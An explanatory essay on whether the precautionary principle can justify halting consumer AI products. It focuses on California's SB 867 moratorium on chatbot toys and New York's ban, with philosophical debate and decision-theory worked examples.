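# Whether a Consumer Technology Can Rightly Be Halted for Its Social Costs: The Precautionary Principle and Consumer AI Products

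## What halting a consumer technology means

Governments sometimes stop the sale of a product that many people want because they think it harms society, and sometimes they act before anyone has proved the harm. The argument for acting early usually rests on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The principle comes from environmental policy. Consumer AI products are AI systems that companies offer directly to the public. In 2026 California, and then a second American state, used this kind of reasoning to stop the sale of one such product, children's toys with a chatbot inside.

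### California's Senate Bill 867

SB 867, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, bans making, selling, holding for sale or offering to a retailer any toy that includes a companion chatbot. The ban ends on January 1, 2031. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as any physical product that its maker or seller designs, makes or markets as a plaything for children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user.

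The bill's age limit changed twice. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), the January version covered toys for children 12 or younger, a February amendment raised the limit to under 18, and the Assembly lowered it to under 16 on August 27. An amendment earlier in August added the word "physical", which keeps pure software out of the law. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in May. On August 31, the Assembly passed it 74 to 1 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes with no votes against.

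Supporters presented the law as a delay. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it, said in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* that it "hits the pause button" so that the state could get protections right. California already has strict rules on toxic substances and choking hazards in toys, but no comparable rules on what a toy might say to a child. Testers had found toys that discussed sex and told them where to look for knives. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote that it "takes a precautionary approach to this emerging technology", in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 867* (2026).

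Two organisations registered opposition, both objecting more to the drafting than to the idea. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was so loose that it would cover ordinary products and invite lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law, but the enacted text contains no such condition.

### Bans, moratoria and narrower limits

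A halt is any legal stop on making, selling or offering a product, for everyone or for one group. A ban is a halt with no end date, while a moratorium has an end date or a stated condition for lifting it. Politicians often use the two words interchangeably. *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), from the Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes, calls the same New York bill a "moratorium" in the headline and a "five-year ban" in the line below it.

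The distinction between a moratorium and a ban matters because legislatures often do nothing. If California's lawmakers do nothing before 2031, chatbot toys return to the shops, whereas a ban would keep them out for good. It also matters whether a moratorium ends on a date or on a condition. While campaigning for the bill, Padilla wanted to stop AI toys "until they are proven safe for kids" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla's Proposed Moratorium*). SB 867 has no such test and will expire even if nobody has shown the toys to be safe or written the rules it was meant to allow time for.

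New York's version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on November 24, 2026, lasts five years and carries fines of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). Unlike California's, it also sets up a task force, which MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes, to study how the toys affect children's development. How much that study will help depends on when it starts. The Toy Association, the industry's trade body, summarised a draft in March in *AI in Toys* (2026) under which the study committee would have convened only after four years.

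Two narrower tools sit beside the full halt. An age limit stops a company from offering a product to people below a certain age. A feature limit leaves the product on sale but takes away some of what it does. California enacted examples of both on the day Newsom signed SB 867, and Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes them. One law limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot and requires its operator to alert parents when it detects a threat of self-harm; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported it. The other gives social media companies a choice: drop features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or keep those users off entirely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the second law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a full ban for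 under-16s. The objection is a fair warning about the vocabulary, since a limit on enough features is a halt under another name. (New York, too, passed a law in October 2026 against certain chatbot features for minors.)

SB 867 halts a way of packaging the technology for children, and the term "age limit" fits it poorly. The number 16 appears in the law's definition of the product, but the law does not mention the buyer's age, so a shop may not sell the talking bear even to a 40-year-old collector. The law also does not apply to companion chatbots on children's phones, which fall under other California rules.

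Companies can also withdraw a product on their own. LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amazon removed most of these toys from its listings in early December 2026 after pressure from child advocacy groups. For a parent who wants to buy one, this may have much the same effect as a law. But Amazon can reverse its decision at any time, and other sellers don't have to follow it.

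### Private cost, social cost and the size of the public

The private cost of a product is the cost to the person who chooses it, in money, time and any harm to that person. The social cost is the total cost to everyone, including the private cost and any cost to people who never bought or used the product. People choose most goods for their own use, but parents choose toys for their children, so they feel any harm to the child only indirectly.

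Harm to complete outsiders is harder to picture with a chatbot than with a factory chimney. OpenAI gave an example in its 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, which the Senate's analysts quote in the SB 867 file. Users can interrupt the model whenever they like, and it defers to them. Doing the same to a person would be rude, and OpenAI raised the possibility that long use would shift social norms. If it did, some of the harm would fall on the people whom chatbot users interrupt. OpenAI had not measured this effect and suggested it as something to investigate. In the same passage, it noted that needing less human company might benefit lonely people.

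The effect of a halt also depends on whether a product is new or already in wide use. Padilla's office described chatbot toys as "an entirely new class of products", though it complained in the same press release that they had flooded the market. Halting these toys would require few families to give anything up. General chatbots, however, are already in wide use. The Assembly committee cites a rough estimate from April 2025 that 115 to 180 million people used generative AI every day, and use has grown since then. Halting general chatbots would immediately take away something that people have built into their work and habits.

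In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI, and that adolescents have to learn to use such systems safely. About eleven months later he signed a total halt on the toys. The decisions are consistent if one thinks, as many people would, that a teenager loses more by growing up without chatbots than a small child loses by having an ordinary teddy bear.

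### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Saying that nobody has proved the harm can mean several things, for which decision theorists have separate terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines three of them. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes of an action and can assign each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

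Suppose that shops sell 50,000 chatbot bears. If long experience showed that one bear in 10,000 leads to an injury, a regulator could expect about five injuries and weigh them against the bears' benefits. This is a case of risk, which ordinary safety regulation handles well enough. Now suppose that the only defensible estimates range from one in a million to one in a hundred. The expected number of injuries then ranges from almost zero to 500, and the regulator can no longer use the same calculation to decide what to do. Under ignorance, the regulator cannot even begin the calculation, because the injury that matters may be one that nobody has thought to count.

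Chatbot toys fall mostly under uncertainty. The tests established that certain bad outcomes can happen, but they covered only a handful of toys, with adults asking the questions, so they don't show how often those outcomes occur when children play at home. The long-term effects are closer to ignorance, because no child who grew up with such a toy is yet an adult, and any list of possible effects would be guesswork. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California relied on this lack of knowledge when it told the legislature that children "should not be the testing ground" for such products. Not knowing the long-term effects is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence of harm, and effects that nobody has predicted could as easily be good.

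### Where the precautionary principle came from

The precautionary principle first took legal form in West German environmental policy in the 1970s, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight". Much of its appeal comes from cases in which regulators waited too long for proof. The standard example is asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

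The two most quoted wordings of the precautionary principle come from later texts. Governments adopted the first, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on the second at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread. They wrote that when an activity threatens to harm human health or the environment, precautionary measures should be taken even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

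The Wingspread statement is much stronger than the Rio wording. Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, so a government can still decline to act because action would cost too much or because the threat is minor. Under Wingspread, the government ought to act even if the threat is not serious or irreversible, and the company bears the burden of proof. The statement tempers this by requiring an open and democratic process and a review of every alternative, including no action. Children Now's phrase "a precautionary approach" is close to the language of Rio, while Padilla's "until they are proven safe" fits the Wingspread statement.

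Rio covers only the environment. Wingspread adds human health, which plainly includes self-harm and perhaps a child's development, but including worse manners or fewer friendships is a stretch. Neither text was written with products like a talking bear in mind, and anyone who wants to halt a product for its *social* costs is extending the principle and has to defend the extension.

### What a halt has to get right

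What conditions must hold for a halt to be right, and does any consumer AI product meet them? SB 867's critics outside the legislature are useful here because they dispute different premises of the argument for a halt.

*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that the ban is poorly matched to the threat. The bill treats a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards, so manufacturers have no reason to compete on safety. California's other toy rules name a hazard and set a standard, and Reason wanted the same here. The objection is a good one but weaker than it seems, because a manufacturer can still sell a talking toy that isn't a companion and can prepare a safer product for 2031. According to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), the Toy Association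 also opposes moratoria and prefers study, and in March it was drafting voluntary guidelines for its members. There is little evidence so far on whether milder measures like these would protect children about as well as a ban.

In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) disputed the claim that the pause provides useful time. He wrote that researchers on young people and technology know very little about AI toys, and that a sales halt helps to guarantee they will know about as little in 2031. This seems partly right. SB 867 does not forbid owning a chatbot toy, so laboratories can keep testing them, and other states still allow their sale. But researchers will have fewer new families to observe in California, and the law does not fund research. If the case for a moratorium is that people will know more when it ends, someone has to do the research in the meantime.

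A supporter of a halt must show that the possible harm is grave and that the evidence for it, though short of proof, is more than a hunch. The harm must also be one that users' own choice does not excuse, either because it falls on other people or because the users are in no position to choose. The halt must prevent the harm instead of moving it to another device, and it must do enough good to justify the lost benefits. There must also be no milder rule that would work nearly as well. Several of these conditions look easy to meet for an AI toy bear sold for three-year-olds, who don't choose the toy and would lose little without it. A halt is much harder to justify for a general chatbot that adults use every day for work, and companion chatbots for adults fall somewhere in between.

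## How the precautionary principle works as a rule

The Rio and Wingspread texts are two of many wordings of the precautionary principle. *Navigating Through the Precautionary Principle(s)* (Bravo, 2023) notes that the philosopher Per Sandin had collected nineteen by 1999. Most wordings share an if-then structure with three parts that vary. If a threat is bad enough (the harm condition) and the evidence for it is strong enough (the knowledge condition), then someone should take a certain action against it (the remedy).

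The effect of the precautionary principle depends less on its structure than on the harm, evidence and remedy it specifies. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel gives two examples in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. In one, the possibility that an activity leads to irreversible harm is enough to ban it. In the other, there must be some scientific evidence of such harm, and the remedy is to switch to an alternative if a feasible one exists. The first version would stop almost anything, while the second would leave most products on sale. Politicians who say that the principle supports halting AI toys therefore tell us little unless they specify which harm, and how much evidence of it, would justify a halt.

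Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, add a fourth blank for how strongly the rule recommends the remedy. A rule may require a halt or only permit one. If it only permits a halt, a legislature that does nothing hasn't broken the rule. In their view, the Rio wording neither requires nor permits a halt, and only rules out a bad argument.

### Evidence, threat and remedy

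The economist Alan Randall summarized the principle's structure in 2011, in a sentence quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Once a threat's seriousness passes a level *T* and the evidence for it passes a level *E*, the remedy should be stronger than a level *R*. Randall defines a threat as a chance of harm, so *T* covers both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. *E* covers how much is known about that severity and likelihood. For AI toys, the tests give strong evidence that the toys can give bad advice, but weak evidence of how often that advice does harm.

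Randall wants a remedy to protect people and also to produce evidence, both about the threat and about which remedies work. A remedy that is more likely to produce evidence can be justified by a less serious threat and weaker existing evidence. New York's halt on AI toys comes with a task force to study their effects, and California's does not. On Randall's reasoning, New York could therefore justify its halt on weaker evidence, if the study starts early enough to be useful. Selling the toys only to a few hundred families who agreed to let researchers observe them would require even weaker evidence. If Hinduja is right that the pause will teach researchers very little, justifying it would require a more serious threat and stronger evidence.

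Randall's own version of the principle requires credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat of disproportionate harm. If that evidence exists, the remedy should be stronger than ordinary risk management would recommend. Ordinary risk management means estimating the probabilities and choosing the option with the best balance of expected benefits and costs. He thinks governments still have to weigh the principle against other moral, political, economic and legal considerations.

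### Steel's three parts

Steel's version is more elaborate and gives more guidance on how to specify the details. Its first part is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. This only rules out decision-making methods that stall whenever the science is uncertain. It doesn't determine which policy to choose, such as whether a regulator should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water.

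The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this trivial, since everyone already accepts that precautions don't require absolute proof. But cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so a regulator who acts only when the analysis is favourable cannot act when the probabilities are unknown. Steel is therefore probably right that the first part excludes something governments really do.

The second part, which Steel calls the "tripod", consists of the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy. He doesn't fix any of the three in advance. The third part, proportionality, says how to adjust them to one another, so that the remedy matches the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel breaks it into two requirements:

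- **Consistency:** a version of the principle cannot justify a remedy that the same version would forbid.
- **Efficiency:** among the remedies that a version can consistently recommend, the less costly one is preferable.

In his review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson discusses how Steel applies the consistency requirement to climate change. Suppose the rule is to act against any plausible catastrophe. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which Steel counts as a catastrophe. He doesn't count the cost of an effective carbon tax, an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050, as a catastrophe. The rule therefore recommends the tax without also recommending against it. War is a harder case because a war can itself be catastrophic, and Steel mentions the American invasion of Iraq in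 2003. If no version of the principle can recommend the invasion without also forbidding it, the principle cannot justify it.

To apply the precautionary principle, a regulator first chooses a safety target, and the harm condition is a failure to meet that target. The regulator then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule does not forbid its own remedy. Starting low keeps the demand for evidence from becoming an excuse for delay. Finally, the regulator chooses the cheapest remedy that the rule does not forbid. According to Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, under one version that Steel favours, governments should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe.

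The remedy also has to meet the safety target, because efficiency, read literally, would favour a warning label nearly every time: labels are cheap and harm almost nobody. Bravo describes a fuller test of proportionality, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that makes this requirement explicit. Under Birch's test, a remedy must be adequate, not excessive, compatible with fundamental rights and accompanied by reasonable compensation, and cost is used only to break ties.

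### An AI toy and a general chatbot

For AI toys sold for small children, a regulator might aim to ensure that no toy leads a child into serious injury or seriously impairs a child's development. The lowest standard of evidence would require only that such harm be possible. That standard is too low, because the rule would then forbid both selling the toys and halting their sale. A toy might harm a child, but a child who would have learned to speak from a talking toy might also fall behind without it.

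The regulator therefore raises the standard of evidence to a plausible mechanism backed by some observation. The toys still trigger the rule, because they gave testers dangerous advice that a small child may well follow. The halt does not trigger it, or at least not clearly, because it is hard to say how an ordinary teddy bear would injure a child or hold one back, so the halt passes the consistency test.

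Whether the halt also passes the efficiency test depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. A content standard might prevent bad advice at a lower cost. But a filter won't stop a three-year-old from becoming attached to a machine that acts like a friend, because the companionship itself causes the attachment. SB 867 limits its costs somewhat by leaving talking toys that can't sustain a relationship on sale and by expiring in 2031. Steel's steps allow this halt, but they don't show that every less costly remedy would fail.

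For a general chatbot that hundreds of millions of adults use, the target might instead be that no product should seriously damage many people's mental health or abilities. This harm also has a plausible mechanism. People who let a machine write and reason for them get less practice, and some who are already unwell may confide in it and get worse.

But the regulator has to ask the same questions about a ban. One person may rely on a chatbot to understand a diagnosis, another to write in a second language or to keep up at work. Taking it away from everyone at once could seriously damage some people's health or livelihoods, and this mechanism is at least as plausible as the one by which the chatbot might cause harm. By the same standard of evidence, the rule forbids the ban as well. The regulator could demand stronger evidence, such as harm measured in large studies, but that would resolve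 the conflict only if the evidence against the chatbot met the higher standard and the evidence against the ban did not. When people already depend on a product, the losses from a ban are often easier to foresee than the harm from the product.

The remaining remedies are those too mild to do serious harm themselves, such as warnings, limits on particular features or a duty to monitor users' welfare. The consistency test gives different results for the toy and the chatbot. Both products could do serious harm by a plausible mechanism, but halting the toy would do little damage, while banning the chatbot could do a lot.

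A halt therefore passes the consistency test most easily when a product is new and nobody depends on it, which is also when people know least about it. A ban on general chatbots would have passed more easily in 2022 than it would today, but it would still have deprived people of the benefits. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) point out in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* that such losses count too, even though it is difficult to miss what we never had.

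### The objection that the rule forbids everything

Sunstein mainly criticizes what he calls the strong version of the principle, which requires regulation for any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. He argues that every option carries some such risk, including regulation itself, so the rule forbids whatever a government might do and gives it no guidance. His wording of the strong version in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* is nearly the same as Wingspread's.

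Manson made a similar objection in 1999, arguing that any action might have unforeseen catastrophic consequences, and so might failing to take it. Sandin and colleagues give the example of taking tomorrow off work, which might start a world war through some freak chain of causes, as might going to work.

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm attacked a more careful wording of the principle in 2002. In *Reply to Sandin*, Holm restates it as covering only threats of harm that is serious, irreversible and irremediable. But it calls for effective measures, such as a moratorium, even if the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. Harris and Holm argued that such a rule could stop a technology before it started. Just before the first genetically modified plant was produced, people had identified important risks, largely by extrapolation and speculation because little empirical knowledge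 existed. Those risks could have triggered a halt, and so could the risks identified at each later step. Such a halt may also prevent the experiments that could justify lifting it.

The objection applies to real products, such as companion chatbots for adults. A rule might require a government to stop anything that could plausibly cause serious psychological harm. A companion chatbot could cause such harm if a user withdrew from friends or followed its bad advice while distressed. But a widower might talk to one every evening and to hardly anyone else. A ban would suddenly take away his main source of company, which could plausibly cause him serious harm too. The rule would therefore require the government both to ban the product and not to ban it. A moratorium that shut down existing services would create the same problem, because he would still lose the chatbot.

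Sunstein thinks psychology helps explain why people overlook the downsides of precautions. According to a summary of his view by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, people hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they focus on the losses a new product might bring and neglect the benefits that regulation would prevent. This bias may explain some of the support for halting new products. But it could also work against a ban on a companion chatbot that people already use, because the ban would take away something they have.

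### Replies to the objection

Sandin and colleagues reply that critics have misread the principle. They could not find any authoritative version that requires precautions without particular evidence of a possible hazard. A regulator can also set a threshold and ignore any risk below it. Their example is an invented food colouring with a 1 in 10¹⁹ lifetime chance of causing cancer. A sensible threshold would exclude that risk, as well as far-fetched ones such as a world war starting because someone took a day off.

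Holm answers that strict wordings exist in binding treaties. The 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea requires its parties to take preventive measures when there is reason to assume that substances may create hazards to health, harm ecosystems or even damage amenities. Steel's objection to the threshold is stronger, because the contradiction returns if the harm from the remedy is also above the threshold. The widower's loss would be well above any threshold low enough to cover the harms that people fear from companion chatbots.

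Sandin has another reply, based on the meaning of "precaution". In *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution* (2004), he argues that a precaution is always a precaution with respect to something. He used this idea against Harris and Holm in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006). Steel recounts Sandin's example of surgeons who prescribe antibiotics before an operation as a precaution against infection. Overuse of antibiotics may breed resistant bacteria, but in this context the prescription is not a precaution against that, so the principle does not contradict itself.

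Steel objects that nothing justifies ignoring plausible and significant harms when making a decision, and he seems to be right. A government could call a ban on companion chatbots a precaution against dependence, but doing so would only leave the harm to the widower out of the discussion.

Some philosophers appeal instead to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel points out that this works against regulation, because regulating is something a government does. If a ban hurts the widower, the government has harmed him, whereas if the chatbot hurts him, the government has only failed to protect him. Randall more usefully points out that the objection rests on the assumption that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal, and that they usually were not in the environmental cases that supporters of the principle cite. The risks do look unequal for AI toys,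 but people disagree about whether they are for adult companion chatbots.

Steel accepts much of the objection and replies with the consistency requirement. If a version of the principle forbids the remedy it is used to justify, the regulator has to change the version or choose a milder remedy. For companion chatbots, a government might stop companies from taking on new users while letting the widower keep his account, or it might restrict the features that encourage dependence. Under the first option, lonely people who haven't yet signed up would lose something, but not a companion they already rely on.

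The drawback of this reply is that sometimes no version of the principle will support a ban. Supporters of a ban then need another argument, because they cannot say that precaution requires it.

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, thinks that Steel's test is weaker than it appears. It can show that a version of the principle fails to justify a particular remedy, but not that the version itself is wrong. Even a version that always contradicted itself would only be inapplicable, like the rule "do not needlessly torture unicorns". Many versions also pass the test while differing greatly in how much people must give up for safety. Steel's instruction to use the lowest workable standard of evidence narrows the choice, but the safety target remains a moral decision. For example, a government that wants no adult to become dependent on a chatbot will restrict far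 more than a government that wants no adult to die because of one.

Manson has a different complaint, that Steel's system counts the same danger two or three times. Steel wants scientists to consider how harmful a mistake would be when they decide how much evidence is enough. Regulators then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' results, because the government has told them to prefer such rules. So an AI toy could fail several tests because of one suspicion. This is a real problem, but a government can reduce it by asking scientists to report how strong their evidence is and leaving most of the caution to the people who decide.

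Sandin and colleagues concede that the principle can tempt decision-makers to fix on one conspicuous threat and ignore the risks of acting against it. They blame narrow framing, which would also mislead people using any other decision rule, and recommend applying the principle to its own remedies. Their recommendation is close to Steel's consistency test. The OECD takes a similar view of energy technologies, where it thinks the main question is which choice would be precautionary. For companion chatbots, the precautionary choice may well be neither free sale nor a ban.

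### Loneliness, weaker learning and the scope of the principle

The case for the principle is strongest for health and environmental hazards, partly because of a historical argument. Steel argues that when people have systematically made one type of serious error, they should look for a corrective. He finds many long and harmful delays in dealing with environmental hazards, but few cases where rushing to regulate did harm. In several supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had not regulated at all, and in others they had taken only mild steps, such as requiring a warning label on American products that contained the sweetener saccharin.

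Boyer objects that this argument supports a narrower principle than the one Steel uses. The argument covers public policy on plausible catastrophes for health and the environment, yet Steel also applies the principle to pre-emptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer doesn't rule out a wider scope and suggests economics as a natural extension, but he wants an argument for widening the scope.

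To make a similar argument about social costs, someone would have to compare the social harms that governments noticed too late with the social alarms that came to nothing, and it's not obvious how the comparison would turn out. But Steel's explanation of the environmental errors also applies fairly well to social costs. He thinks delay is likely when an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or distant. A company that sells companion chatbots earns money now, while any increase in loneliness might take years to show and be hard to trace to the product. So there is some reason to expect governments to act too late here as well, even without a record of their having done so.

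Diffuse harms are also hard to fit into the harm condition. Steel calls climate change potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. If a hundred million students each learned slightly less because of chatbots, the total loss might be very large without anyone suffering severely. A regulator can't tell from the words "serious or irreversible" how to treat a large sum of small losses. Manson complains that Steel leaves "catastrophic" unclear and in practice uses "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to recover from. A student who let a chatbot write two years of essays can still learn to write, but a small child who missed out on learning to get along with other children might find it harder to catch up.

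Bravo restricts the precautionary principle to health and the environment for now. He notes that some philosophers and courts have applied it to other kinds of harm, but this extension remains so controversial that he does not adopt it. Some social costs can still fall under the principle as health costs, as severe loneliness plausibly does.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar offer a foundation for the precautionary principle that doesn't depend on the subject it is applied to. They start from a UNESCO wording that calls for action against "morally unacceptable harm" that is scientifically plausible but uncertain. Following the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur, they count a harm as unacceptable when it may fall on people who have not freely and knowingly accepted the risk. On this view, people may choose to play Russian roulette with their own lives but not with someone else's, however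 small the chance of a death.

On this view, damage to a small child's learning could qualify if it were serious enough. The loneliness of an adult who chose a companion chatbot knowing the risks would not. A slight increase in rudeness among strangers would be too small a harm to count. The case for applying the principle is therefore strong for AI toys and much weaker for products that informed adults choose for themselves.

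### Supporters and opponents of applying the principle to AI

People have already applied the principle to AI. *Precautionary Principle (version 2)* (Munthe, 2020) lists AI among the technologies to which ethicists have applied it, and the supporters of SB 867 applied it to one kind of AI product. The principle has been part of the European Union's treaties since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the EU's AI Act to it. The Act sorts AI applications by their expected risk and requires high-risk ones to be rigorously tested and approved before they go on the market.

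The most radical opponents reject precaution as a general attitude to technology. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska defend a "Proactionary Imperative", under which people have a moral duty to promote innovation and deal with its problems as they arise, because humanity thrives only through innovation. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar reply that people may innovate without it following that they ought to. But they accept that putting safety before gains is not the only rational way to face an uncertain risk, so they rest the principle on consent instead of on rationality alone.

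Around early 2025, Ethics Unwrapped applied the harm and knowledge conditions to AI as a whole. It found the harm condition "surely met", since many experts feared very serious damage, but doubted that the evidence was good enough, because experts disagreed so sharply. Its answer to whether the principle gave meaningful help was "Probably not". Part of the difficulty was the breadth of the subject. Halting all AI development would also hold back vaccine research and work on protein folding, and it is hard to compare such losses with a catastrophe of unknown probability. Halting a single consumer product, such as a talking toy bear, would not involve either loss.

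The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to precautionary rules for large language models in a 2024 paper, two years before the first state halted AI toys. It argued that regulators had designed their risk frameworks for an older kind of AI that analyses big data sets, and that these frameworks are a poor fit for chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also warned that the principle could distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. It preferred case-by-case rules for specific applications to general rules for the whole technology. SB 867 covers only companion chatbots inside children's toys, which is about as specific as an AI rule can be, so opponents who share the institute's preference still need an argument against this particular halt.

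## Choosing between sale, ban and moratorium under uncertainty

A regulator can follow every precautionary text and still have to choose between leaving a product on sale, banning it and halting it for a few years. Steel's proportionality requires the remedy to fit the threat, but all three may fit. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when people know the possible outcomes but not how likely they are. The rules often give different answers, and small changes in the facts can reverse those answers, so it helps to try them on a case with numbers.

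### An invented product

Suppose a company wants to sell a new chatbot toy, and nobody knows whether it is benign or harmful. The government can allow the sale, ban the toy or impose a four-year moratorium. All the numbers that follow are invented. Over its whole time on the market, the toy would be worth +10 to society if benign and −40 if harmful, with 40 percent of either total falling in the first four years. Assume for now that research during the moratorium always shows which kind of toy it is. A benign toy then goes on sale four years late and brings the remaining 60 percent of its benefit, or +6, while a harmful toy is never sold.

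| | If benign | If harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | +10 | −40 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Moratorium | +6 | 0 | 4 |

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the chance that the toy is harmful. Sale is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, and the moratorium is worth 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 6*p*. Sale beats the moratorium only if 10 − 50*p* > 6 − 6*p*, or *p* < 1/11, about 9 percent. The ban never beats the moratorium, because it does equally well if the toy is harmful and worse if it is benign. Without the moratorium, sale would beat the ban up to *p* = 0.2. The option to wait and find out therefore roughly halves the risk that a government should accept in allowing immediate sale.

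This rule works only if someone can supply *p*. Suppose experts' estimates range from 2 to 15 percent. At 2 percent, sale is better than the moratorium by about 3.1, and at 15 percent the moratorium is better by 2.6. The regulator therefore has to choose a figure within that range before applying the rule, and that choice determines the result.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. The regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. For the toy, this rules out sale, which could end at −40, and leaves the ban and the moratorium tied at 0. The regulator also needs little information, because maximin only requires ranking the outcomes from best to worst.

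Maximin requires extreme caution. It would rule out the toy even if a harmful one were worth −1 instead of −40, and even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even though choosing it means giving up the chance of 15.

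*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for giving bad outcomes this much attention. The first is that people who cannot assign precise probabilities to the outcomes should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight however well the probabilities are known. Over a halt of several years, a legislature that relies on the first reason should become less cautious as the evidence improves, whereas one that relies on the second might keep the toy off the market even after researchers had measured the risk fairly well.

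Minimax regret also takes account of lost benefits. An option's regret is the difference between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the toy proves benign, the regret is 10 for a ban and 4 for the moratorium. If it proves harmful, the regret for sale is 40. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the moratorium. Unlike maximin, it responds to the size of the harm. If selling a harmful toy yielded only −3, the rule would select sale, because the moratorium would still risk a regret of 4. But the regulator has to measure the outcomes on a common scale, not just rank them.

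The two rules can conflict over which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson invented a case in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, but it would always do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson sets the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, while the worst outcome of treatment is −17, so the better choice under maximin is to leave the lake alone. Under minimax regret, the better choice is to treat it, because doing nothing risks a regret of 7, if the chemical would have worked, while treatment risks a regret of only 5.

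Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he defends maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Their view seems better for consumer products. A ban that takes away the benefits without preventing the harm is like the wasted chemical, but a government that refused to act whenever its remedy might fail would rarely act.

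### What a moratorium has to teach

So far the moratorium has done very well, but mostly because we assumed that it reveals whether the toy is harmful. Suppose instead that the government learns nothing during the four years. If it then allows the sale, the outcomes are +6 for a benign toy and −24 for a harmful one, with an expected value of 6 − 30*p*, which is 60 percent of the value of immediate sale. Immediate sale is therefore better when *p* is below 0.2, while above 0.2 the government should keep the toy off the market after the four years as well, which amounts to a ban. The uninformative moratorium can tie with one of the other options but is never strictly the best, and the same holds under maximin and minimax regret.

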